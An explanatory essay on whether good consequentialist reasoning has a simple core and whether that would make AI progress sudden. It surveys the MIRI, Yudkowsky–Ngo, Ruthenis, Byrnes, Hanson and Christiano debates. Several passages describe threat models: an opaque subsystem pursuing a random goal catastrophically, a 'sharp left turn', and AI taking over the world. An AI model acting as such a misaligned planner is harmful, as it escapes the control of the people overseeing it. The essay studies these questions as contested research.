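# Is there a simple core of consequentialist reasoning, and would it make AI progress lumpy?

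## What the hypothesis says

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing an action because one predicts that it will lead to an outcome one prefers. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Oxford tomorrow goes to the airport because she expects that doing so will get her there. This way of thinking is distinct from consequentialism, the ethical theory that judges acts by their results. Some AI researchers suspect that one short procedure, a "simple core", explains why this kind of thinking works in fields as different as chess and engineering. Many who find this plausible also suspect that a highly capable AI system must contain the core, and that a system would become much more capable all at once when it acquired it. Other researchers think that capable planning consists of many skills and pieces of knowledge, and that AI systems will get better at it gradually.

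### The procedure and its parts

Arbital, a reference wiki on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), breaks consequentialist reasoning into four abilities: predicting the outcomes of different actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and outputting those actions. Because predictions are usually uncertain, the reasoner also needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes rather than only ranking them, so that it can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

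A route planner makes a small example. The streets form a grid, the program can move one block north, south, east or west, and it looks three moves ahead, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences. The goal is a café two blocks east and one block north. The whole procedure fits in five lines:

```
for each sequence of three moves:
    result = predict(start, sequence)
    value = score(result)
    if value is the highest so far: best = sequence
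output best
```

On an open grid, 3 of the 64 sequences end at the café: east-east-north, east-north-east and north-east-east. If roadworks close the second block of the street running east, the program, given an updated map, predicts that east-east-north will fail, which leaves two routes. If the user also dislikes hills and the first block north is steep, north-east-east scores lower and the program outputs east-north-east. Every change in the answer comes from the map (inside `predict`) or the user's preferences (inside `score`), while the five lines stay the same. For a real city, the map and preferences would run to millions of entries, but the loop would not change. The map is a toy version of what AI researchers call a world model, which is whatever a system uses to predict what follows from an action.

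Those five lines are short, but they compare every sequence of moves, and there are about a million sequences of ten moves and about a trillion of twenty. A planner that copes with real problems has to find the promising sequences without trying the rest. In backward chaining, for example, the planner starts from the desired outcome, works out what would bring it about, and repeats this step until it reaches something it can do now. The hypothesis is that whatever makes consequentialist reasoning *good*, in the sense that it works on large problems with limited time, is also short.

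The hypothesis can be true even if other things have no short description. Arbital's *Complexity of value* contrasts truth-finding, which one can at least try to reduce to a simple ideal, with human values, which seem to have no core. A system could therefore combine a short search procedure with a very long scoring function.

Plenty of successful behaviour involves no such procedure. In Arbital's example, a program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may just repeat what won before. Trained responses like these, which give a good action at once without comparing alternatives, are learned heuristics. They work as long as the game stays the same. A large effect on the world doesn't show that anything planned it either. As *consequentialists one way pattern traps* points out, the Covid virus would be a consequentialist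 by that standard, because it mutated around vaccines.

It is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is planning or acting from habit, and also hard to separate how it plans from what its goal is. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), observers cannot uniquely split an agent's behaviour into a planning method and the reward it pursues, even if they favour simple explanations. Someone who keeps walking past the café may be a competent planner who dislikes coffee, or a poor one who loves it. To claim that a system uses a particular procedure, we therefore need evidence about its internals or assumptions about its goals, as well as a record of its behaviour.

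### What "simple" means

The usual measure of simplicity in this debate is Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program that produces a given object or behaviour. In symbols,

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where p is a program and U is a fixed computer that runs it. A string of a million alternating ones and zeros has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, since no program does much better than to list the results. Then there are the first million digits of pi. They look as patternless as coin flips, yet a short program computes them. Researchers who call good consequentialist reasoning "low-K" think that it resembles pi in this respect: the behaviour is endlessly varied, and something brief generates it once the knowledge is there.

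A trained neural network consists of billions of numbers rather than readable code, but one can ask how long a Python program that did the same thing would be. This is more a thought experiment than a measurement. No general method computes K, and changing the programming language can shift it by a constant, so small differences between short programs mean little. K also ignores running time. A program of a few lines could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it. Similarly, a short description of good planning would leave open whether any machine could carry it out in practice.

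### Where the phrase comes from

The vocabulary is older than the hypothesis in its present form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used "consequentialism" for a style of cognition in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (dated 13 November 2007 in MinibearRex's 2011 rerun of the post). In a follow-up, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagined taking everything that evolution built into an animal's instincts and making it explicit knowledge "running on a core consequentialist". He was already separating a general procedure from a large store of knowledge.

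The phrase "simple core" entered the debate ten years later. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* credits Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, with a write-up of the motivations for MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", which covered decision theory, reasoning under limited computing power and related topics. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, by the head of technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, describes the aim of this research as a complete and principled account of basic reasoning and decision-making.

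Taylor began by distinguishing top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning in an AI system. Top-level reasoning uses algorithms that the system's designers understand. Subsystem reasoning happens inside the components those algorithms produce, and by default the designers do not understand it step by step. Her first example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its top level includes training by self-play and Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations of the game and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo also has a policy network, a neural network that proposes moves. Nobody wrote down how this network arrives at its proposals, and Taylor allowed that it might do some predicting of consequences on its own. She judged that the top level, through search and self-play, still explained most of AlphaGo's performance.

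Taylor said MIRI worried that this would not last. Humans can carry out plans over months or years, and can pursue skills or money as stand-ins for long-term success; AI systems in 2017 could not. On this view, the first systems able to change the course of history would use good consequentialist reasoning of this kind. Ordinary development would not put that reasoning at the top level, so it would arise in a subsystem with a more or less random goal and lead to catastrophe. Taylor listed several ways to avoid this. People could do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, or researchers could learn to align a "messy" system whose planning sits in an opaque part. MIRI's approach was to work out in theory what good consequentialist reasoning consists of, hoping to find "some simple core of good reasoning", and build AI on that basis. Taylor asked for clearer arguments for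 the small core, and thought the focus on problems like decision theory rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments that this was not quite his view. He believed that good consequentialist reasoning is low-K, and that designers who understand it will be better able to build systems where it happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". But he did not believe that designers must understand it to build something highly capable. He wrote that he would worry less if he did. If capability required understanding, nobody could build a dangerous planner by accident.

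Taylor replied that she had instead meant that the simple core must appear *somewhere* in a highly capable system, whether or not anyone understands it. In the same comment she suggested a weaker version, in which designers must understand the core to understand how the system behaves at a high level. Soares, one of the people best known for taking the idea seriously, found it fairly plausible that the core must appear somewhere, at least in the kinds of design that humans could reach, but he was not very confident of this and his argument did not depend on it. He said the weaker version did not seem to address his concern, which was that people can get highly capable reasoning without understanding the core and will then find the system much harder to align. He held firmly only that the core is compact and useful to know.

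*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes two possible theories of agents. The more modest one would be good enough to build at least one advanced system whose behaviour its makers can predict, while the more ambitious one could predict the behaviour of any advanced system, however it was built. Soares's position needs only the modest theory. If every capable system had the core, the ambitious theory would seem much less far-fetched.

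Others in the thread doubted the premises. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the post, expected the first world-changing systems to reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo does within Go. Another commenter agreed that the opaque subsystems would become smarter than the top level, but expected them to contain "a pile of hacks" with no simple and complete description. A third asked why the argument needed the word "good", since a clumsy, domain-bound planner with the wrong goal would be dangerous too. That objection seems right, and it means that the fear of misaligned planners doesn't depend on whether there is a simple core.

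### Four claims under one name

The exchange between Taylor and Soares turned on the difference between two claims, and the debate usually runs at least four together.

One claim of the hypothesis is that a short program captures what makes good consequentialist reasoning good, not counting the world model and the scoring. The view that such reasoning is a pile of hacks directly contradicts this.

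A further claim is that highly capable systems must contain the core. This doesn't follow from the core's existence, because a system can be good at a task without using the short method for it. Long multiplication takes only a few lines to state, for example, but a clerk with a large enough book of multiplication tables never needs it. The argument for necessity is that such a book grows quickly with the size of the numbers, and an AI system in an open-ended world would similarly face too many situations to store an answer for each.

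Another part of the hypothesis is that a system either has the core or lacks it. This does not follow from the core being compact. The five-line route planner could look one move ahead or three, and its map could be right about half the streets or nearly all of them. The whole procedure is present in every case, yet the quality of the routes still improves by degrees. Having the core would make a sharp difference only if partial or approximate versions were nearly worthless, or if the other ingredients were already in place.

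The last claim concerns whether good planning comes bundled with other general abilities, such as learning new subjects and modelling other people, so that nobody can build one without the rest. If it doesn't, a developer might be able to build a system that predicts very well but hardly plans at all. Arbital's picture of planning across domains suggests how a bundle might form. A chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rented car, which gets someone to the supermarket for milk. A planner that follows this chain needs to understand something about every step. Taylor's tool option, by contrast, requires that people can do the planning themselves and still get much of the benefit of AI.

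*Secret sauce for intelligence*, on Issa Rice's wiki, divides the wider dispute about intelligence in a similar way. Its separate framings are whether progress comes in a few chunks, whether intelligence is simple, whether people can understand it, and whether it is a single technology to specialise in, like a car, or a name for many technologies together, like a city.

### Lumps, discontinuities and thresholds

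Progress is lumpy when a few large advances supply much of the total gain. For example, if ten innovations together doubled a program's strength and one of them accounted for most of that gain, progress was lumpy, no matter how long it took.

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If a score has risen by 5 points a year and a new method adds 50 points at once, the discontinuity is ten years. AI Impacts acknowledges that deciding how to extend the earlier trend takes judgement, and the choice affects the result. If the score had been doubling every year, the same 50 points might have been expected. Progress can also be lumpy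 without discontinuities if the large advances come regularly enough to form the trend.

A threshold is the level at which an ingredient goes from adding little to adding much. A simple core could be such an ingredient, but thresholds can exist without one. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, considers the possibility that early humans crossed a threshold only when many factors had each become good enough. In that case, the last factor to arrive would produce a sudden gain, even with no single short procedure behind it.

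Forecasters care whether AI progress is lumpy because gradual growth lets them extrapolate and lets developers learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. A large jump could prevent both. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks a takeover of the world is possible without a step change in anything, but less likely.

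## The case for a simple core

In September 2021 Yudkowsky set out his reasons for expecting a simple core in a series of text conversations with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Soares moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing whether an AI system could do outstanding intellectual work, such as alignment research, without also being a powerful planner. Ngo thought it could, and found it plausible that developers would build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for doubt. He asked readers not to treat any one of them as his main reason, because what he argues for depends on where the other person gets stuck.

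### One pattern for many problems

Yudkowsky thinks of a hard problem as a search for an input, such as a design, a proof or a plan, whose result would score high. The route planner's problem has this form, and so does designing a car. But designing a car involves many smaller problems, such as choosing an alloy, deciding what to test first, finding out why the engine overheats, and getting a supplier to deliver on time. A designer could use a separate trick for each, or handle them all by working out what each option would lead to and choosing the best.

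AI developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky argues that such a process will usually find overlapping patterns that serve all the subproblems before it finds a separate solution to each. This may be because a small improvement to a pattern shared by a hundred subproblems helps with all of them, while an improvement to a specialised trick helps with only one. But this assumes that the shared pattern is useful from early on. If it only helps once several parts of it work together, training could produce the tricks first and keep them. Yudkowsky allowed that the outcome depends on how hard one optimises and on whether gradient descent can optimise a given system that hard. He offered no measurements of whether shared patterns or separate solutions usually come first.

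Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with cars. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones. The system needs no training on blue cars, because steering them takes almost exactly the same patterns. He thought that proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people have more in common than they appear to, and that people who don't know what the common part is will overestimate how easy it is to get one ability without the others. As a hint that he was right, he pointed out that the human brain has a visual cortex but no region for designing cars. In 2008 he had argued about AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson, who by Yudkowsky's account expected AI to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had a simpler design than he had expected and generalised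 more widely.

The car example works because paint makes no difference to driving. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the differences between planning an experiment and manipulating a person are equally superficial, so the example explains Yudkowsky's view without giving much reason to accept it. Ngo also saw a bias in the other direction, because people tend to lump human abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much too ready to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

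Ngo described an AI scientist that had trained only on experiments lasting hours or days. He thought it might lose track of what it was doing over a week or a month, because long-term memory is a separate skill that it would never have practised. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, the developers had trained it to use about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) of preceding text, and it could then use about 4,000. The tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, but it wouldn't have surprised Yudkowsky. One model's memory for text is weak evidence about month-long projects, but experiments can at least settle this kind of question.

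When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as saying that an AI capable of very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general and flexible way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. For example, one could in principle build an AI that drives red cars well but is helpless in a blue one. He expected only that the first good driver of red cars to come out of training would be able to drive blue ones too. This is weaker than the claim that every highly capable system must contain the core, since a skilled engineer with enough time could in principle build one without it.

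### Why rules take more space than goals

Ngo suggested that minds might naturally work by something like deontology, the ethical view that people should follow rules whatever the consequences. An AI might, for instance, have obedience as its rough goal as easily as some outcome. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour to achieve. A planner works out that behaviour as it goes along, whereas a rule book that did as well would need a vast number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that".

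In the route-planning example, the number of rules grows quickly. Suppose a neighbourhood has 20 blocks of street, each of which may be open or closed on a given day. That makes 2²⁰ possible maps, or about a million. A complete rule book would need an entry for each map, even for a single starting point and destination, while the five-line planner would need no new lines.

Ngo agreed that consequentialist reasoning is valuable for this reason, and said he had only meant to ask which high-level goals come naturally. Jaan Tallinn, who was following the discussion, added that rules are also useful for coordination, because people find it easier to trust someone who sticks to rules and will accept some loss of competence in return.

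The argument shows that planning is far more compact than a rule book with the perfect response to every situation, but nobody would write such a book. A single rule such as "if the way east is blocked, go north and try again" covers thousands of maps, and its only drawback is an occasional poor route. A system with many such rules could do well without comparing alternatives, and a large neural network can hold a great many. How planning compares with a large stock of decent heuristics depends on how unfamiliar the situations are and how serious a mistake would be.

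### A large brain with something simple in it

In their third conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why human planning works in environments so different from the one it evolved in. Ngo saw two possible reasons: people can reflect on how they plan, or the new environment strongly resembles the old one. Yudkowsky said neither was needed. "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple", he said, and a very simple pattern can carry over to only weakly similar situations. He counted the Moon landings, by a species that evolved on the savanna, as strong evidence of this.

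Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean that the parts of a system's thinking don't undo one another's work. In his example, someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, swaps it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Each trade may look fine alone, but the person ends up with one apple fewer and nothing in return. Training that penalises such losses pushes the system towards choosing as if it had a single set of preferences. Yudkowsky drew on coherence theorems, which connect consistent choices with having a utility function.

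He compared this with arithmetic. If each step of a long calculation follows the local rules, the last line is a true statement about numbers, even though nothing in the person's head checks it against all the numbers there are. Similarly, he thought, a mind can act much like an ideal planner although no part of it is one.

The core, as Yudkowsky pictures it, may not be a component that one could find and remove. He and Ngo discussed where the consequentialist reasoning is in a cat hunting a mouse. When the cat misses, its brain may change slightly in many places, and the next time it acts on the changed responses. No part of the brain needs to be running a search at that moment, because past hunts have shaped the responses towards catching the mouse. People also search through imagined plans, which Yudkowsky considered part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

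*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, makes the general claim that a relatively simple structure explains why general intelligence exists. One can accept this and still doubt that there is a short program for general intelligence. Natural selection has a very short explanation: organisms vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some variations lead to more offspring. That explains why a hawk's eye works so well, but the eye is still complex, and the explanation wouldn't help anyone build one quickly. If the coherence in the brain is simple in this sense, the theory of good planning could fit on a page even if every good planner were a large collection of parts that happen to work toward the same ends. In that case, Yudkowsky and the people who expect "a pile of hacks" could both be right. His argument lends some support to the idea that general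 intelligence has a short explanation, but less to the idea that it comes from a short ingredient that a system could gain all at once.

### Plans like lasers, and the sharp left turn

Soares summarized Yudkowsky's view as he understood it, focusing on the plan rather than the planner. If a plan for founding a company makes its owner rich almost every time, whatever competitors do, it must include ways to notice trouble and get back on course. This is true even if no mind with goals wrote the plan. Its parts work together like the light in a laser, and it will reach a distant goal despite obstacles. By contrast, Soares said, a plan from GPT-3 to save the world would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that defeat one another.

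Soares held that a plan succeeds to the extent that its actions work together as a consequentialist's would. He compared this with learning the layout of a maze, where a person's mental map matches the maze only to the extent that they draw walls where there is evidence of walls. He thought that ordinary training would tend to make an AI system's plans more coordinated in this way, much as it tends to make its beliefs more accurate.

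Ngo argued that an AI could reason about consequences without trying to bring anything about. For example, it could be given an imaginary situation and a goal, and describe the best way to reach the goal. Yudkowsky conceded that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he replied that if someone entered the real world as the imaginary situation, the system would produce plans for the real world without any change to its internals. Ngo's distinction still holds, because a planner that waits for questions differs from one that acts by itself. But Yudkowsky's reply shows that the planning ability is the same in both.

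Soares described the AI systems of 2021 as memorising "zillions of shallow patterns", and expected a "phase shift" once AI could make deep, laser-like plans. He admitted that GPT had surprised him and that shallow patterns might surprise him again. His post the following year made "sharp left turn" a standard name for this shift, in which an AI system's capabilities abruptly generalise far beyond what it could do before.

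The laser comparison doesn't support the claim that the change would be abrupt. If plans work to the extent that their parts fit together, then a slightly better fit should make a plan work slightly better. A company whose departments agree about most things gets more done than one whose departments agree about half. A sudden change would require a threshold of coherence, and Soares's summary gives no reason to expect one.

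*Why I Think Abrupt AI Takeoff*, a short post, offers a possible reason to expect sudden progress. Understanding within a single field often jumps when someone finds a powerful new abstraction. A new component of a general thinking system would help in every field, so a jump there would improve all of them at once. The post cites "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones correctly. But a commenter pointed out that the best-known graph of grokking makes it look more sudden than it was, because the time axis is logarithmic. Each step along the axis stands for ten times as much training as the one before, which compresses the later stages. By the commenter's reading of one figure, grokking began about 3% of the way through training, leaving the other 97% for the improvement to unfold. The same commenter thought that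 cultural learning could explain humanity's rapid rise without a small gain in generality having had a large effect.

Yudkowsky was less committed to abruptness than his allies. In the third conversation, Soares described him as pretty confident that there would be no long "half-capable" period between shallow pattern-matchers and dangerous planners. Yudkowsky replied that his view allowed such a period, though he didn't expect it to last. He thought some tasks would first become possible with a laser-like system, such as designing a way to make two strawberries identical down to their cells. An AI doing this would more or less have to invent a branch of engineering in a field where it couldn't easily run many detailed simulations. He also thought shallow patterns might combine into a narrow planner that never learned about the wider world, though he didn't expect this.

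### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, went further in 2023. He argued that general intelligence is binary, so that a system either has it or doesn't. He compared it with Turing-completeness, the property of a computing system that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. A system that just misses being Turing-complete can never do some computations, however long it runs. Ruthenis also compared general intelligence with probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements for reasoning under uncertainty allow only one set of rules. He thought general intelligence could likewise be all-or-nothing, with only one correct way to do it.

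He thinks people are generally intelligent because they can form a concept of anything that mathematics can describe, and can then bundle many things into a new concept with rules of its own. For example, they can treat a long run of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market. Any agent in a world too big to model in full has to simplify in this way, and it can't know in advance what concepts it will need. So it needs an algorithm that can plan with any concept, including one it has just made up.

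A commenter objected that computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of this combination, is an imaginary agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings. To the commenter's knowledge, practical approximations to AIXI had not performed correspondingly better than narrower methods. Ruthenis replied that the hard part is planning with concepts the system has worked out for itself. In Ruthenis's example, an animal has to taste a new fruit, and learns what it is and whether it is good at the same moment, whereas a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out decent tactics before playing. The commenter thought this underestimated animals.

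Ruthenis's reply answers the objection but weakens the analogy. Turing-completeness is sharp because its definition ignores limits on time and memory, and these limits are much of what separates good planners from bad ones. Planning with self-made concepts seems to come in degrees. In an hour, one player might think up a single useful idea about the new game, while another might think up ten and see how they combine. Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but still expected no jump, because the learned heuristics underneath would steadily become more complex and more general until the system became universal. Ruthenis thought that a universal system would be able to build on its own ideas without waiting for new experiments, and so would improve much faster. The commenter pointed to existing feedback loops, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI, and saw no reason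 why the new loop should be much stronger.

Ruthenis also expected a delay between the change inside a system and any change in what it can do. The general component might at first have little computing power and little influence on the rest of the system, much as modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. This expectation is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test, because the view fits both sudden improvement, which would mean the component has matured, and gradual improvement, which could mean it is still weak.

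Ruthenis had the same difficulty with the language models of 2023. A model could solve an equation whose variable had a nonsense name such as "vulpnftj", which was almost certainly not a variable in its training data. He suspected that the model had only learned a template with a blank for the variable's name, and that all its apparent flexibility came from similar templates at higher levels of abstraction. He concluded that such models had a huge store of ready-made methods and no ability to invent new ones, but admitted that this is hard to check from the outside. Even a new board game, for example, might be a blend of games the model already knew. A commenter proposed a better test, which was to remove a whole scientific field from the training data and see whether the model could reinvent it when shown the problems that gave rise to it. One such field would be the theory of how much computation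 different problems require. Ruthenis agreed that this test would be useful.

In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes a more recent version of the case that doesn't depend on what language models can do. He expects that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered yet and which today's language models lack. If he is right, we can infer little from steady progress in language models about how suddenly AI will advance once someone finds it. The successes of language models aren't evidence for this core, and their failures are only weak evidence for it, since they could fall short for many reasons.

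These authors therefore agree on less than their shared phrase suggests. Yudkowsky thinks the core is a pattern that can run all through a mind, and that training will probably produce it in some form. Ruthenis thinks it is a distinct component, which could be present but weak. Byrnes thinks it has yet to be discovered. If researchers found no planning module in a capable language model that was clearly inventing new methods, that would be evidence against Ruthenis's view. It would be little evidence against Yudkowsky's, since he doesn't expect a cat to have such a module, or against Byrnes's, since he expects the core to be somewhere other than in language models.

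### Should a deep theory have made predictions?

In 2008 Yudkowsky emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself, but deep learning then produced large gains without it. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had trusted one powerful abstraction too much, and might be doing so again with consequentialist reasoning. Yudkowsky replied that his argument was about what happens after AI becomes capable enough, and that nothing had refuted it. Developers had first done something more boring, he said, applying thousands of specialised chips to the problem, and it worked. Ngo answered that a forecast needs the further premise that nothing else will happen first. He was right, and any forecast about planners needs the same premise.

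Yudkowsky had presented expected utility, the idea of weighing how good each outcome is by how likely it is, as the deep structure behind good planning. Ngo then asked for successful predictions that nobody would have made without this theory. He expected there to be some, because deep theories tend to give insights in unexpected areas. He pointed out that people easily overrate a theory that elegantly fits the facts they already have. Scientists guard against this by making predictions that could turn out false, and he was surprised that Yudkowsky seemed unconcerned about the lack of them.

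Yudkowsky said that the theory does make predictions, but such ordinary ones that people made them long ago. People want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act on both. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone already knew that, but it is still a real prediction, because without evolution organisms would have no reason to enjoy sex rather than rolling down hills.

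He also predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will usually come to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood and divide its resources between competing plans accordingly. That prediction was still open in 2021. He would have loved a theory with a record of detailed, confirmed forecasts, but there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He thought it better to reason from those than to pretend to have no theory. He said he was less confident than he would be about a law of thermodynamics. If he had been that confident, he would have told Ngo flatly that a safe, powerful planner was as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

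Part of the disagreement was about what kind of thing expected utility is. Yudkowsky asked Ngo for a novel prediction that came from the notion of probability. Ngo suggested applications of the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which he thought would be too easy. He later added that probability is a tool for describing things, unlike Newton's theory of gravity, which could be false. He thought the useful question was whether a given system resembles the abstraction. Ngo wasn't sure the abstraction was precise enough for anyone to answer that question outside artificial settings.

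A reader of the dialogue supplied the sort of prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, which wastes energy if both reactions run at once. Under expected utility theory, one should be able to assign a value to each substance in the cell at any moment so that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it creates. The reader knew of no experiment that had checked this, and expected apparent exceptions to have some benefit that biologists had missed. If no such benefit were found, that would count heavily against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example. Even if the prediction held, though, it would show only that evolved cells use resources consistently, which bacteria do without planning.

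The simple core is a claim about what minds and trained networks contain, so it needs evidence, although Yudkowsky is right that nobody has to justify arithmetic by its predictions. His everyday examples don't provide much evidence, because a person with a large collection of good habits would also want things, expect things and look for ways around a regulation. Distinguishing a simple core from a collection of habits would require a prediction about how abilities spread. For example, researchers could train a network on one kind of many-step problem and test it throughout training on other kinds that look nothing like it. If the network learns a shared pattern, it should get better at all of them at about the same time. If it learns separate tricks, it should improve only on the kind it practised.

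## The case for many parts and gradual growth

The economist Robin Hanson would have thought many separate tricks more likely than a simple core. He debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the way to general intelligence, improve itself and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson agreed that AI could one day make the economy grow far faster, but he expected many firms to share the gains because each would depend on knowledge and tools that others had built.

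### Ability as a stock of knowledge

Hanson's reason was that most of a mind's ability lies in its content, meaning the facts, methods and tools it has built up. Innovations that help with nearly everything are rare, and most help with only one kind of task. A hospital, for example, improves through hundreds of changes, such as a new antibiotic, a sharper scanner or a checklist for surgeons. Even with a perfect method for choosing between treatments, its doctors would still need to know what each treatment does.

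In a later post Hanson compared intelligence with "betterness", a single word for all the ways that things like cars, schools and kitchens improve. Nobody expects to discover one ingredient that makes all of them better. He suspected that "intelligence" was a similar word for being good at many mental tasks.

AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat had already named part of this idea the knowledge principle. They argued that a program's performance depends mainly on its knowledge of the subject and much less on its method of reasoning. The principle came out of work on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections by backward chaining through hundreds of rules. Researchers later removed the rules and kept the reasoning program, which they called EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". EMYCIN could not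 diagnose anything on its own, but it could interpret breathing tests once it was given rules about lung disease.

EMYCIN was a compact procedure that worked in more than one field, like the five-line route planner, so the knowledge principle is compatible with a simple core. But the principle contradicts the idea that a system gains a great deal as soon as it gets the core, because EMYCIN had the whole procedure from the start and became useful only as people added rules. Someone who believes in a simple core could answer that EMYCIN couldn't learn, and that a better core would collect its own knowledge and might do so very quickly.

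Lenat himself expected something like that. In the 1980s he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, and hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it could learn the rest by reading. Hanson praised the project during the debate. The speedup would have come from accumulated knowledge, without a new way of reasoning, so even someone who accepts the knowledge principle can expect sudden progress.

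In arguing against Hanson, Yudkowsky observed that the brain has no region for designing cars. A reader of the 2021 conversations asked whether anyone could have observed anything else. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so anyone who proves them must use abilities that evolved for other purposes. The observation does show that people can reuse old abilities in new fields, but it is weak evidence about how much new knowledge they need each time. Car designers spend years learning their trade.

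### Both sides claim GPT-3

Yudkowsky counted GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson. He said that, on a spectrum from Hanson's view to his own, reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own was.

Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson. But he thought it also counted against Yudkowsky's belief that the ability to do something like mathematics is closely tied to pursuing outcomes in the world, because GPT-3 could do a variety of reasoning tasks but wasn't much of an agent. Ngo said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models to act in complex environments before the models could reason.

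Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a complicated story, a huge number of memorised shallow patterns interacting with one another, which is very unlike what natural selection produced in humans. He suspected that adding more layers to such a model would not be enough for general intelligence. One sign was that nobody could simply make GPT-3 search more deeply, as one can with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games. Ngo accepted the contrast with natural selection but argued that if developers train AI so differently from the way evolution built humans, they may well get systems that are more intelligent than people and less inclined to pursue goals.

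GPT-3 is weaker evidence than either side suggested, because it bears more on how a system learns than on how it plans. Its architecture can be described briefly, which counts against anyone who expected a hand-built module for every subject. But GPT-3 would be as useless without its training text as MYCIN would be without its rules, so a defender of Hanson can say that the text supplied the content and the simple design was only a good way to absorb it. Later language models cannot show what text prediction alone would have led to, because developers have also trained them heavily on tasks with many steps.

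### The slightly worse version comes first

In early 2017 MIRI described Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, as pursuing a different research direction from its own. This was the work on "messy" systems that Taylor had mentioned, and it didn't depend on anyone finding a simple core. A year later, in *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave a widely discussed argument for gradual progress.

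He starts from the idea that a slightly worse way of doing something is easier to work out than a better one. So before anyone builds an AI system that can do everything a person can, someone will probably build one that is a little less capable. That system would also transform the world, because it would make the economy grow almost as fast and be almost as useful to the military. People will already be using it by the time the better system arrives, so the step between them will look small.

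Suppose a system can design a working computer chip in a day without help. There would probably have been an earlier system that took a week, or one that made mistakes an engineer had to fix. Chip makers would have paid well for either, and would have spent some of what they earned from it on improving it.

Christiano turned the argument into a forecast about world output, the total value of everything people produce. He expects output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and to double over eight years before it doubles over two. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano thinks AI powerful enough for growth of 50% a year will come before AI powerful enough for 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

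This view is called "slow takeoff", but it implies that AI changes the world sooner. Both sides expect explosive growth eventually. They disagree about how much AI will do before then, and Christiano's side expects it to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by that point. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so the forecast remains untested.

Christiano considered two reasons why there might be no slightly worse version. The first is that intelligence might have a "secret sauce", a single ingredient that makes most of the difference. People who believe this usually point to how quickly humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. Christiano gave that some weight, but replied that evolution had not been selecting for intelligence the way AI developers do.

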